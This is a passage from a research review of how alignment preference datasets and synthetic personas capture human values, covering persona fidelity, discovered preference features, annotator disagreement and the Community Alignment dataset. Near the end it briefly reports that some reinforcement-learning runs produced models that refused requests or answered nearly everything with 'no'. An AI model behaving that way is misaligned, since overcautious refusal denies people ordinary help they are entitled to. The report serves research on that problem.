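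Drawing attributes from conversations has a clear advantage, because they reflect matters that arise when people use chatbots. Their range still depends on the sample, and 60,000 of the team's 64,000 dialogues and samples came from one source. As with the Multifaceted Collection, the size of the list is also a poor measure of its breadth. A vegan entry, for example, adds a node without making the tree any better at representing moral disagreement.

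The system creates a person by first drawing age, gender, occupation and location from prepared tables, partly to avoid the language model's majority-culture defaults. The model then infers the person's core values from those facts, followed by their attitude to life, life stories and hobbies. This reintroduces the defaults in the person's values, where they do the most harm. If the model associates 60-year-old farmers with tradition, it will give most such farmers traditional values and generate the remaining details to match.

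Wang, Zhou and colleagues compared DeepPersona's personas with real respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, using six questions in each of six countries. One measure was the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two groups' answers. For the United States it was 0.33, compared with 0.58 for a simpler method that prompts the model with a culture. This is an improvement, but a gap of 33 percentage points is still large. A second test, on the Big Five personality traits, is hard to interpret because DeepPersona's reported scores for Argentina and India are identical to three decimal places on all four measures, which looks like an error.

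More detail doesn't always improve a persona. In the team's own tests of personalised answers, quality peaked at 200 to 250 attributes per person and fell at 300. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* found that adding more model-written content to personas can increase bias in simulations. The lists of attributes have still kept growing, and *MatrAIx* (2026) has 8.3 billion records with 1,290 dimensions each. Its agents showed or suppressed an assigned behaviour correctly in 91.5% of 400 trials. This is evidence that the agents follow their profiles, but not that the profiles resemble real people.

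### Which attributes do researchers mention?

These datasets are unusually ambitious. In *Whose Personae?*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) examined more ordinary practice. They searched leading AI and language-technology venues for papers published between January 2023 and April 2025 with "persona" in the title or abstract. Two authors independently screened the results, leaving 63 peer-reviewed papers with experiments on language models. Four authors then tested a draft coding scheme on the same subset of papers and revised it where they had disagreed. Two researchers coded each paper and resolved their differences through discussion.

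| Attribute | Papers that mention it | Share of 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 25 | 40% |
| Age | 19 | 30% |
| Race or ethnicity | 17 | 27% |
| Political views | 16 | 25% |
| Education | 14 | 22% |
| Religion | 12 | 19% |
| Non-binary gender | 7 | 11% |
| Economic status | 5 | 8% |
| Language | 5 | 8% |
| Disability | 5 | 8% |
| Sexual orientation | 3 | 5% |
| Veteran status | 1 | 2% |

The shares are low partly because 30 of the papers mention no sociodemographic attribute in their main text. Among the other 33, three-quarters mention gender and just over a third mention religion. Only five papers mention language, although a user's language affects every conversation with a model. The counts cover only the main text, so some papers may list more attributes elsewhere. The table includes only sociodemographic attributes, so it doesn't show how often researchers include beliefs about family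 or authority.

Reusing datasets explains some of the uniformity, as it does with lists of answer qualities. A third of the studies used an existing dataset such as PersonaChat without changes, and another 16% made only minor changes. Twenty-seven of the 63 studies aimed to represent an undifferentiated "general population", and only 22 (35%) discussed whether their personas were representative. Leaving out that discussion matters a good deal for a paper that claims to represent people in general, though perhaps not much for one about fictional characters.

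### Naming an attribute and sampling it correctly

A dataset can include religion and still get its distribution wrong, for instance by making 90% of its users Catholic. In *MetaPersona*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) say that existing methods lack a principled basis for choosing which attributes to include and what values to give them. Their framework retrieves social-science findings on the task and uses them to estimate how attributes depend on one another.

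NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a set of a million synthetic Korean adults released in April 2026, shows how hard the second decision is. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, compared it with official statistics for 204 combinations of sex, age group and province. They used the total variation distance:

D = ½ Σ |q − p|

Here p is the share of the real population with a given combination, q is the share of the personas with it, and the sum runs over all 204 combinations. D is the most by which the dataset can over- or under-represent any group defined by these three attributes. It was 1.81 percentage points against the resident register for April 2026 and 0.56 against the 2024 census of Korean nationals. A dataset with the right totals for each attribute but no relationship between the attributes would have scored 5.20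 against the register, so the personas reproduce these combinations well.

The threefold difference between 1.81 and 0.56 comes entirely from the choice of reference. The register counts people at their registered address and includes Koreans who live abroad, while this census count excludes them. As the population changed, the register also moved by 1.60 points between January 2025 and April 2026, more than twice the smallest distance between the personas and any month of the register. A claim that a dataset "matches the population" therefore needs a date and a definition of whom the population includes.

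Other combinations in the same dataset are much less accurate. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, examined attributes that NVIDIA, according to its documentation, treated as independent influences on occupation. In a survey of Korean graduates, the share who work as plant and machine operators differs by 14.8 percentage points between engineering and humanities graduates, but in the personas the gap is 1.0 point. In the personas, women's share of male-dominated occupations is two to three times the official figure, although the size of the mismatch depends on how job titles are categorized. The proportion in military service stays between 1.1% and 1.7%, compared with a conscription baseline of 26% to 29%.

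Errors like these affect any estimate that depends on a combination of attributes. In a country where half the people are eldest children, half are devout, and 40% are both, a dataset that assigns the two attributes independently would make only 25% of its personas both. If devout eldest children were the only people who preferred the longer answer about the job offer, the dataset would understate support for that answer by 15 percentage points, even though it has the right share of eldest children and of devout people.

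How much this matters depends on the aim. A model meant to match a population's views needs personas in the right proportions, and those personas must also answer as their real counterparts would. Song and Hong therefore call demographic alignment necessary but not sufficient. A model meant to follow a view the user has stated needs examples of that view more than it needs the right proportions, so a developer might sensibly include extra examples of a small religious minority.

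Wrong proportions are also easier to repair than missing attributes, because reweighting the records can correct proportions but can't add an attribute that the records don't contain. Song and Hong reweighted the Korean records so that the totals for sex, age and province matched the April 2026 register, which reduced D from 1.81 to 0.73 points. Weighting each of the 204 combinations directly reduced it to zero.

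## Which dimensions emerge when researchers start from people's choices?

Researchers can take choices that people have already made and look for features that predict them, rather than writing a list of preferences first. This could reveal preferences that nobody thought to list, but most of the resulting lists are about response style and general quality. The main exception comes from Community Alignment, a dataset for which one model wrote responses meant to reflect different values.

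### Twenty-one reasons from Chatbot Arena

*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* started with 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations and kept the 18,319 that were in English, had a single turn and did not end in a tie. For each one, the researchers told GPT-4o which response the user had preferred and asked it for the likely reasons. This produced 4,469 distinct preferences, which GPT-4o merged into 230 categories. The researchers then kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the conversations.

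Clarity appears in 48% of the conversations, thoroughness in 39% and accuracy in 29%. Conciseness and relevance follow at 15% each, then engagement at 11% and innovation at 5%. The shares add up to more than 100% because most conversations have two preferences. The other 14 categories each appear in 1% to 4% of conversations, and some have misleading names, such as "environment", which covers tone, and "concentration", which means focus. None of the 21 categories is a belief about how people should live. The closest is "diversity", which includes acknowledging several perspectives.

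The paper says that its 21 categories cover more than 89%, but it gives three different descriptions of what that percentage measures. The first is the share of the 4,469 distinct preferences, which cannot be right, because the counts in the paper's tables add up to 2,752, or 62%. The second is variation between individuals, but the procedure pools everyone's choices and never compares one person with another. The third, the share of the dataset, is the most plausible, but it is a less impressive result because clarity alone applies to almost half of the dataset.

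The researchers also checked the reasons with 50 English speakers in the United States. Each saw 20 comparisons, was told which response most people preferred, and ticked the likely reasons from a list of five candidates plus "other reason(s)". They ticked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other" 8.35% of the time, so the paper concludes that its categories cover over 90% of real human preferences. But the raters were guessing at strangers' reasons, and it is easier to tick a plausible reason than to decide that something else explains the choice. The check shows that other people find GPT-4o's guesses sensible, but it is much weaker evidence of why the original visitors chose as they did.

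This procedure was unlikely to keep rare preferences. A category had to appear in about 183 conversations to pass the 1% cut-off, and 209 of the 230 categories did not. Politics makes up 2.27% of the data, so a preference that appeared in 40% of political conversations and nowhere else would reach only 0.9% and be dropped. The English filter also removed any preference found mainly among people who write in other languages.

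For values, the wording of the request to GPT-4o probably mattered most, because it asked for the "most likely stylistic reason(s)". If a visitor chose the longer answer about the job offer because they believed in duty to parents, this wording would have steered GPT-4o towards thoroughness or empathy instead. Even without the word "stylistic", a model asked for the most likely reason will tend to give a common one.

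### Principles that reproduce the choices

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, test whether a discovered list can reproduce the original choices. Constitutional AI uses a written list of principles, called a constitution, to guide a model's judgements. The inverse method starts with the judgements and works back to a list:

1. A language model reads each pair and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
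2. A clustering algorithm groups similar principles.
3. The program keeps one principle from each group.
4. The model applies each principle to the pairs, and either picks a response or marks the principle as irrelevant.
5. The program drops principles that do not help to predict the choices. By default, it also drops those that are relevant to less than 10% of the pairs.

The 10% threshold excludes even more of the rare preferences than the 1% threshold used for Chatbot Arena. But the method can find preferences for qualities that no one would list as good. When the team tested candidate principles on about 13,000 choices, picking the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57% of the relevant choices in Chatbot Arena and 58% in PRISM. Picking the response that put neutrality ahead of information matched 58% in PRISM but only 41% in Chatbot Arena.

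Findeis and colleagues also used the method to explain a difference between two groups of PRISM participants. Those born in one region had ranked the model Mistral-7B unusually high, and those born in another had ranked Llama-2-7B unusually low. The resulting constitutions suggested that the first group wanted concise answers and that the second often wanted more detail. Although PRISM covers many controversial topics, the explanation was again about length. The evidence is thin, with 30 pairs for one group, 80 for the other and no separate test data. The researchers also warn that several constitutions may explain the same choices equally well, and that none shows what the annotators were thinking.

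A follow-up, *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the lists depend heavily on the models that write and apply them. It tested the method with six sets of models on three datasets. Lists of 30 principles reproduced about 65% of choices the models had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing. A model judging with the whole list agreed with a majority vote among the principles only 73% of the time, because a list has no rule for which principle takes priority when two conflict.

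Interpretations of the principles also varied between models. When two different models both judged a principle relevant, they agreed on which response it favoured in 73% of cases, compared with 81% for repeated judgements by the same model. Different models could also derive different principles from the same data and still reproduce the choices about equally well. The choices that the lists fail to reproduce may be noise or may reflect preferences missing from the lists, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two.

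### Starting with the differences between responses

Movva and colleagues give the language model a smaller role. They find the differences between responses statistically and use a model only to name them. They turn each response in a pair into an embedding, a row of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. Without using people's choices, they then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild these differences from 32 features, with about four in use for a typical pair. Because of these limits, each feature tends to capture a difference that recurs across many pairs. A feature's sign shows which response has more of it.

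Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in a short phrase. A smaller model applies the phrase to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if those judgements correlate with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass.

Only then do the researchers use the choices, in a regression for each feature:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

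Here z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are numbers fitted to the data. Because the formula accounts for length separately, β shows how well the feature predicts choices between responses of equal length. The researchers convert β into a change in win rate, the percentage of comparisons that a response is predicted to win.

The researchers applied the method to HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment, LMArena (the current name of Chatbot Arena), Reddit votes, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture. On a score where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction, the features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same choices. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing and 84% of the improvement possible with the full embeddings. The share of the reward model's improvement ranged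 from 30% on HH-RLHF to 93% on LMArena. These percentages are relative to what a model can predict, so a preference that the reward model also misses does not lower them.

Community Alignment allows a better check than the one with 50 raters, because some of its annotators explained their own choices. Of 5,000 explanations, 60% matched at least one of the four features used for the pair being compared, versus 33% when four features were picked at random. Some of the unmatched explanations were brief or vague, but others gave reasons that the features did not capture.

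Movva and colleagues also compared their features with the principles from Inverse Constitutional AI, taking the top ten from each method on five datasets. They found that 43 of the 50 features were statistically significant predictors of people's choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles missed LMArena users' preference for unsafe answers and for headings and lists. The features also missed some preferences, since 21 of the principles still helped predict choices when the researchers tested both sets together.

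### When datasets disagree

To compare datasets, the researchers had a model mark the same features in 10,000 pairs from each. Several features that helped a response in one dataset hurt it in another:

| Feature of the response | Liked in | Disliked in |
|---|---|---|
| Jokes | Reddit, LMArena | HH-RLHF, PRISM |
| Informal tone | Reddit, LMArena | HH-RLHF, PRISM |
| Critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |
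| Refusal of harmful requests | HH-RLHF | LMArena |

The datasets conflict most seriously over refusals. On LMArena, refusing a request lowers a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in that dataset. In most of the pairs where the refusal feature is strongest, one response properly refuses a toxic request and the other complies. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, complying with a violent or illegal request lowers the win rate by 14 points.

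The two groups made their choices in different settings, so these conflicts do not show that they have opposite values. LMArena's visitors type their own requests and presumably want them met, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were paid to judge helpfulness and harm. But developers often mix such datasets for training, and a reward model cannot account for the different settings behind the conflicting choices.

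To remove the effect of the refusal feature, Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the altered data got 46.2% of safety questions right, compared with 8.9% for one trained on the original data and 25% for guessing. Its other scores were about the same. The method can show that LMArena's users dislike refusals, but the developer still has to decide whether a model should learn that preference.

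### Values appear when the responses differ in values

PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start conversations about values, but the features that emerge from them are very different. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in tone and in whether they engage with the question. For example, when asked about abortion, one model gives information and another declines to. Community Alignment's responses are fairly uniform in style but differ in what they recommend.

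In Community Alignment, promoting "traditional, cautious choices that respect authority" raises a response's win rate by 17 points. This feature is close to what divides the two answers about the job offer. Other features are whether a response emphasises community ties, offers cultural or spiritual reflection instead of practical detail, or stresses sustainability. A list discovered in another dataset may therefore lack values because the responses offered no choice between them, even if people care about them.

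The direction of these effects is harder to interpret. Stressing sustainability lowers the win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. Judging from the examples, annotators probably rejected these responses for missing the point. One response advised someone who wanted outfit ideas for a formal event to rent or buy second-hand, and another told a beginner who wanted to build a website to think about its environmental impact. The 17-point gain for tradition may have a similar explanation, if the competing responses were often off topic.

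Community Alignment also records which annotator made each choice, so the researchers could measure how far people differ. The biggest difference was over prose versus bulleted lists. Annotators disliked prose on average, but an estimated 18% prefer it. The effect of traditional, authority-respecting advice on annotators' choices varied by country, and the effect of cultural or spiritual reflection varied with political views. The differences over these value-laden features became visible once the responses varied on them and the data recorded who was choosing.

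### Why annotators disagree

Most datasets merge the annotators' choices into one label. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked at the individual choices in two datasets where several people judged each pair of responses. In MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, people disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs. In HelpSteer2, which has three to five, they disagreed in 24%. Both figures exclude pairs where every annotator saw a tie or only a slight difference.

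The authors developed a list of causes by reading 100 disagreements from each dataset. Three of them then independently coded 50 more from each, and their agreement was moderate, at about 0.6 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect. A disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
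| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or broken output | 14% | 24% |

This is good evidence that disagreement often reflects more than carelessness. It also helps explain why length had almost no correlation with helpfulness in HelpSteer2's averaged ratings. Length was the most common source of disagreement, so at least some annotators cared about it and wanted different things.

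Moral and political disagreement has no separate category. It appears only under refusals, for example when annotators differ over how a model should reject a question with a racist premise. If two people disagreed about whether to leave ageing parents, a coder using this list would have to attribute the disagreement to an unclear request or a difference in style. Such disagreements may be rare in these two datasets. The samples are also small enough that a cause of one disagreement in a hundred could easily have gone unnoticed.

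Reward models tend to hide disagreement of every kind. Zhang and colleagues found that standard models favoured one response about as strongly when annotators were split as when they agreed. Skywork, a leading model, gave its favoured response an average 84% chance of winning when annotators agreed on a winner, and 76% when most of them called a tie. Predicting a range of scores for each response, instead of a single number, made it easier to tell pairs of responses that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on.

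### Dimensions that users can edit

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, July 2026) presents a method that lets people correct what a model infers from their choices. The method first shows a language model pairs of options and asks for reasons to choose each one. The model condenses these reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions and scores every option on them. A person then makes a series of choices, and the system uses them to estimate how much each dimension matters to that person.

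After each choice, the system can show the person three of its inferences, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". In one version of the experiment, people accepted or removed each inference. In another, they could change its strength on a five-level scale. About 450 people made 20 choices each between actions in moral dilemmas, and another 449 did the same with films.

Before users made any edits, the named dimensions predicted choices better than the same number of random dimensions, by 8.1 percentage points on the dilemmas and 6.8 on films. Accepting or removing inferences added a further 4.5 points on the dilemmas but nothing on films. Adjusting the strength of inferences added 2.3 points on the dilemmas and 2.6 on films. People still preferred the film profiles that reflected what they had accepted and removed, even though these profiles predicted their choices no better, so a user's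 approval of a profile is weak evidence that it is accurate.

For the moral dilemmas, the ten dimensions include adherence to tradition, social harmony and financial prudence. The list for language models' responses mostly covers style, such as conciseness, structure, clarity and formality. The closest it comes to values is sustainability and community focus. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test this list with people. It accounts for only 6% of the variation between responses, compared with 15% for the dilemmas, although much of that variation may just be differences in topic.

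The model writes the dimensions without seeing anyone's choices, so they cover only reasons it can generate. Users can change a dimension's weight but cannot add a new one. Someone whose answer to the dilemmas depends on religious duty would have to express that duty through "tradition adherence" or "moral integrity". The researchers say the dimensions may inherit the model's biases, and they did not compare the dimensions with an outside taxonomy.

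### Preferences that a search of the data cannot find

As with the Multifaceted Collection, the length of these lists depends largely on the researchers' settings. Movva and colleagues chose 32 features to balance coverage and repetition. When they allowed 128 on Community Alignment, the number of distinct features rose from 24 to 72, but overall predictions did not improve. A feature can therefore be real and still add almost nothing to average accuracy, as one would expect if the preference matters to few people or in few conversations.

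When people are evenly divided over a feature, their opposite preferences can cancel out, leaving β near zero. This may have happened with length in HelpSteer2's averages. Estimating a separate effect for each person would reveal the split, but that takes many choices from each person, and only Community Alignment, of the seven datasets, had enough.

Researchers also cannot find preferences among people whose conversations they never analysed, or about features that were the same in both responses. Movva and colleagues, for example, removed non-English conversations so that they could check the features themselves, and they acknowledge that some preferences may be specific to a language or culture.

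An advantage of writing the list in advance is that researchers can look for a value even if it is rare. *PrefPalette* combines the two approaches. Its 19 dimensions are fixed, so the model can't discover new ones, but it learns from Reddit votes how much each one matters in 45 communities. It found that voters in a forum for historians favor long answers, while those in a forum for stories of malicious compliance favor sarcasm. Because tradition and conformity are on the list, the model has to give them some weight in every community, even where they seldom come up.

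## Why can a dataset fail to record a preference that its list names?

A dataset can list a value such as tradition and still contain no evidence about it. Researchers can learn how much people care about tradition only from pairs in which one response is more traditional than the other. Language models rarely produce such pairs unless asked, so even a dataset with a broad list and annotators from many countries can miss the preference.

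### Features that do not vary

A standard model of how people choose between two responses makes this precise:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ βⱼΔⱼ)

The index j numbers the features, such as length, warmth and support for duty to parents. Δⱼ is the amount of feature j in response A minus the amount in response B. The weight βⱼ is positive if the annotator likes the feature and negative if they dislike it. Σ sums βⱼΔⱼ over all the features, and σ is again the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry model, with each response's score equal to a weighted sum of its features.

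Suppose both responses about the job offer say "take the job", but only A is warm. The difference in warmth is 1 and the difference in duty is 0. If the annotator's weight for warmth is 1, the probability of choosing A is σ(1), or 73%. It stays at 73% whether the weight for duty is 5, 0 or −5, because that weight is multiplied by zero. If the difference in duty is 0 for every pair in the dataset, every weight for duty fits the recorded choices equally well.

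Collecting more pairs would not help if the responses in each pair still don't differ in whether they appeal to duty. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) derives a limit on the error in the estimated weights, which shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. But the limit covers only combinations of features on which the compared responses differ. A reward model will still score an answer that appeals to duty, but the score will depend on the model's earlier training, not on what annotators chose.

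Zhu and colleagues also showed that a model trained to maximise such a reward can perform badly, however many comparisons there are. They propose discounting answers that are poorly represented in the data. This guards against unfounded guesses, but it can't recover the missing preference and could steer a model further from the answers the dataset lacks.

### Features that always occur together

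Two features can both vary, but a dataset can't separate their effects if they always vary together. Suppose that every response supporting duty to parents is also warm, and that no other response is. Any two responses then differ in warmth exactly as much as they differ in support for duty, so we can estimate only the sum of the weights an annotator gives the two features. An annotator who cares only about warmth (weights 2 and 0), one who cares only about duty (0 and 2), and one who loves warmth but dislikes appeals to duty (5 and −3) will all choose the warm, dutiful response 88% of the time.

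If these annotators had to choose between a brisk answer that says "stay with your parents" and an equally brisk one that doesn't mention duty, the first annotator would choose the "stay with your parents" answer 50% of the time, the second 88% and the third 5%. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) gives the general condition, which is that a matrix built from the differences must be positive definite. This means that no weighted combination of features can be equal for both responses in every pair.

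Qualities that usually occur together cause a milder version of the problem. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) considers a simplified case with two qualities, such as truthfulness and instruction-following, and an annotator who always picks the response with the higher weighted total. Only pairs in which each response is better on one quality can show which quality matters more to the annotator. The share of such pairs is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between the qualities. Half of the pairs are useful when there is no correlation, but only about 14% are when the correlation is 0.9, so a few odd choices can distort the estimate of the annotator's weights.

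### Rare values leave few useful pairs

Suppose each response independently voices a traditional value with probability 0.05. The probability that exactly one response in a pair voices it is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%, so about 950 of 10,000 pairs are informative about that value.

| How the responses are produced | Informative pairs out of 10,000 | Margin of error for the traditional response's win rate |
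|---|---|---|
| Each voices the value with probability 0.05 | about 950 | ±3.2 points |
| Each voices the value with probability 0.005 | about 100 | ±9.8 points |
| Written so that exactly one voices it | 10,000 | ±1.0 point |

The margins are for a 95% confidence interval when the win rate is near 50%. If people actually chose the traditional response 55% of the time, 950 pairs would usually be enough to detect the preference, but 100 would not. Comparing groups is harder because 950 pairs spread evenly over five countries give only 190 each, with a margin of about 7 points.

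Showing four responses at a time raises the chance that at least one differs from the others to about 18.5% in the first case and 2% in the second, but most choices still contain no information about the value.

### Five countries and 21 models

In the Community Alignment study, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens with real models. They surveyed 15,000 people and compared the answers these people preferred with answers written by 21 language models. They used the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, which summarise much of the variation in the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, ties between parents and children and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and individual choice. The second runs from survival values, which stress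 economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions.

The researchers first ran an exploratory study of about 200 people in each country. Participants judged prepared responses to ten prompts and wrote their own ideal responses to four more. The two Inglehart–Welzel value dimensions divided people more clearly than the other two the team had in mind, individualism versus collectivism and views on gender roles.

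For the main survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched the national population on age, gender, education and region, and the US sample also matched it on race. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom". About 70% of the prompts had responses that varied on one of the two dimensions.

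Participants chose among four short responses to each prompt, all from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One was the model's default answer. For the other three, the team had the model write responses from different perspectives on a value, then selected a balanced one and one for each end of the relevant dimension, either traditional to secular-rational or survival to self-expression. Professional translators put the prompts and responses into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Choosing a secular-rational or self-expression response scored 1, a balanced one 0.5 and a traditional or survival one 0. Each person's position on a dimension was their average score on it.

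People within each country differed widely, with many in every quadrant formed by the two dimensions, but the five countries looked much alike. The researchers suggest this is because the prompts were everyday requests, whereas the survey questions behind the dimensions concern matters such as God, abortion and national pride. A country's position in a values survey may therefore be of little use in predicting which answers its people prefer to ordinary requests.

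The models varied far less. Each model answered the same prompts freely, 20 times each, and GPT-4o judged where each answer stood relative to the balanced response. On the hand-labelled responses, it was right 80–84% of the time on the traditional dimension and 88–91% on the survival dimension. In English, almost all of the models' average scores fell in the secular-rational, self-expression quadrant. Only 41% of human scores matched or exceeded the lowest model scores on both dimensions.

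The 41% figure probably makes the difference look more exact than it is. The main analysis excluded choices of the default response, which made up 61% of choices in the United States and 35% in India. If the prompts were divided evenly between the two dimensions, a typical American's position on each is based on about three choices. Averages of three choices vary widely by chance, while the models' scores average over all the prompts. When the researchers included the default responses, people's scores moved towards self-expression, though many were still on the survival side. People's scores stayed balanced on the traditional dimension, so the evidence that models differ from people is strongest there.

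Averaged across models, only 15% of sets of four model answers contained a traditional answer and 30% a survival answer, which bears more directly on building datasets. If the rate were the same for every prompt, about 4% of individual answers would be traditional, close to the 5% in the example above.

These figures are for English. In French, Italian and Portuguese the models leaned the same way but less strongly, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values. Asked to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, a small Llama model emphasised civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but free access, accuracy and time savings in Hindi. The models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones might produce a different mix of values.

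### Why a higher temperature did not help

An obvious remedy is to make the model's output more random. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a list of probabilities. The temperature setting, t, changes those probabilities, as *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) sets out:

Q_t(x) = Q(x)^(1/t) / Σ Q(y)^(1/t)

Q(x) is the original probability of token x, and the sum runs over all possible tokens y. A temperature of t = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Higher values make rare tokens more likely, and values near zero make the model almost always choose the most likely token. If two tokens have probabilities of 95% and 5%, a temperature of 2 raises the rarer token's probability to about 19%.

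Zhang and colleagues compared temperatures of 0, 1 and an intermediate temperature, which they give as 0.5 in one place and 0.1 in another. Raising the temperature did not consistently increase the range of values expressed in the answers, probably because a value depends on what the whole answer recommends, and the same recommendation can be worded in many ways. For example, when GPT-4o answered "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times at a temperature of 1, every answer began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.

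Other studies find that temperature has mixed effects on variety in general. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) had models converse with one another at five temperatures from 0 to 2. The meaning of what they said generally varied most within a conversation at intermediate temperatures, while the highest temperature could add variety in wording but make conversations less coherent. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that higher temperatures did make answers more varied. Having the model think in a mixture of languages at a temperature of 1 added about as much variety as thinking in English at 2. Neither result shows whether the additional variety included traditional values.

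Further training seems to affect the variety of a model's answers more than temperature does. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. Changing the sampling settings, including lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6, reduced this variety by 11% in the base models. Fine-tuning those models on worked examples of reasoning reduced it by 62%. If training has made one kind of advice dominant, a higher temperature mostly produces new wordings of that advice.

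Using more models does not solve the problem either if their responses all have the same tendencies. The responses of PRISM's 21 models varied too little on these two dimensions for ordinary training methods to learn much from them.

### Asking for responses that differ

The alternative is to design the options so that they differ, as consumer researchers have long done. Carson and colleagues (*Marketing Letters*, 1994) describe surveys in which people choose from experimental sets of products so that researchers can learn which attributes matter to the people choosing.

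Zhang and colleagues use what they call negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response in a set makes similar ones less likely. They prompt a single model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values". Although the instruction does not mention tradition, religion or security, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%. When GPT-4o answered the procrastination prompt this way, one response offered to talk through the task, another suggested starting with five minutes of work, and a third said that life isn't all about productivity.

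Negative correlation alone would not explain most of this gain. If 4% of answers are traditional and no two fall in the same set of four, at most 16% of sets contain one. For 60% of sets to contain one, at least 15% of answers must be traditional. Assuming similar rates across prompts, the instruction must therefore have made traditional answers more common as well as spreading them out. The models could evidently already write such answers but rarely did so unasked.

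To see whether training could use the extra variation, the team took the opening prompts from PRISM, with 5,463 for training and 608 for testing. They paired these with three sets of responses: ones that Llama-3.3-70B wrote independently, PRISM's original ones from 21 models, and ones that Llama wrote as deliberately different sets. For each of the four values, a GPT-4o judge played an annotator who always favours that value. The team then trained two Llama models on the judge's choices. The same judge compared each trained model's answers with those of the original model, so 50% means that training had no effect. With direct preference optimization, the larger model reached these win rates:

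| Value to learn | One model, independent responses | 21 models, independent responses | One model, deliberately different responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |

The gain over PRISM's responses is 28.7 points for traditional values, between 25 and 26 points for both self-expression and survival values, and 12.1 points for secular-rational values. The method therefore also helped with self-expression values, which the models already favoured.

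The other three methods were supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, reinforcement learning, and showing the model ten chosen responses as examples. Deliberately different responses improved almost all of these results too, but when the smaller Llama model was given ten survival-oriented responses, its win rate was 42.8%, lower than the 49.4% it reached with examples from PRISM. Some methods still reached 65% or more for self-expression and survival with independent responses.

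Reinforcement learning can also fail when the training responses contain little of the desired value. When the penalty for departing from the original model was too weak, models trained for traditional or survival values on the independent responses tended to start refusing requests. Some of those trained on PRISM's responses answered almost everything with "no".

The judge made every choice, so the experiment isolates the effect of the candidate responses. The labels followed a consistent rule, but the methods still learned little when the responses hardly varied. On 120 hand-labelled comparisons, the judge scored 85.8% on the traditional dimension and 78.3% on the survival dimension. Because the judge both chose the training labels and evaluated the trained models, we can't tell from the win rates whether people with those values would like the models' answers. The researchers also consider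 their positive result weaker than the negative one because they tested the method on only two dimensions.

### The Community Alignment dataset

The team then used the method to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi, and the rest are in English, whereas only about 1% of PRISM's comparisons are in a language other than English. At each turn of a conversation, annotators chose among four responses from Llama-3.3-70B. On the first turn, they saw three deliberately different responses and a default one, and on later turns they saw four different ones. Unlike the HelpSteer3 guidelines, the instructions told annotators to rely only on their own opinions.

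The dataset is especially useful for studying how people differ. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare their choices on the same prompt. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM, which makes individual preferences easier to estimate. Annotators also explained 44% of the choices.

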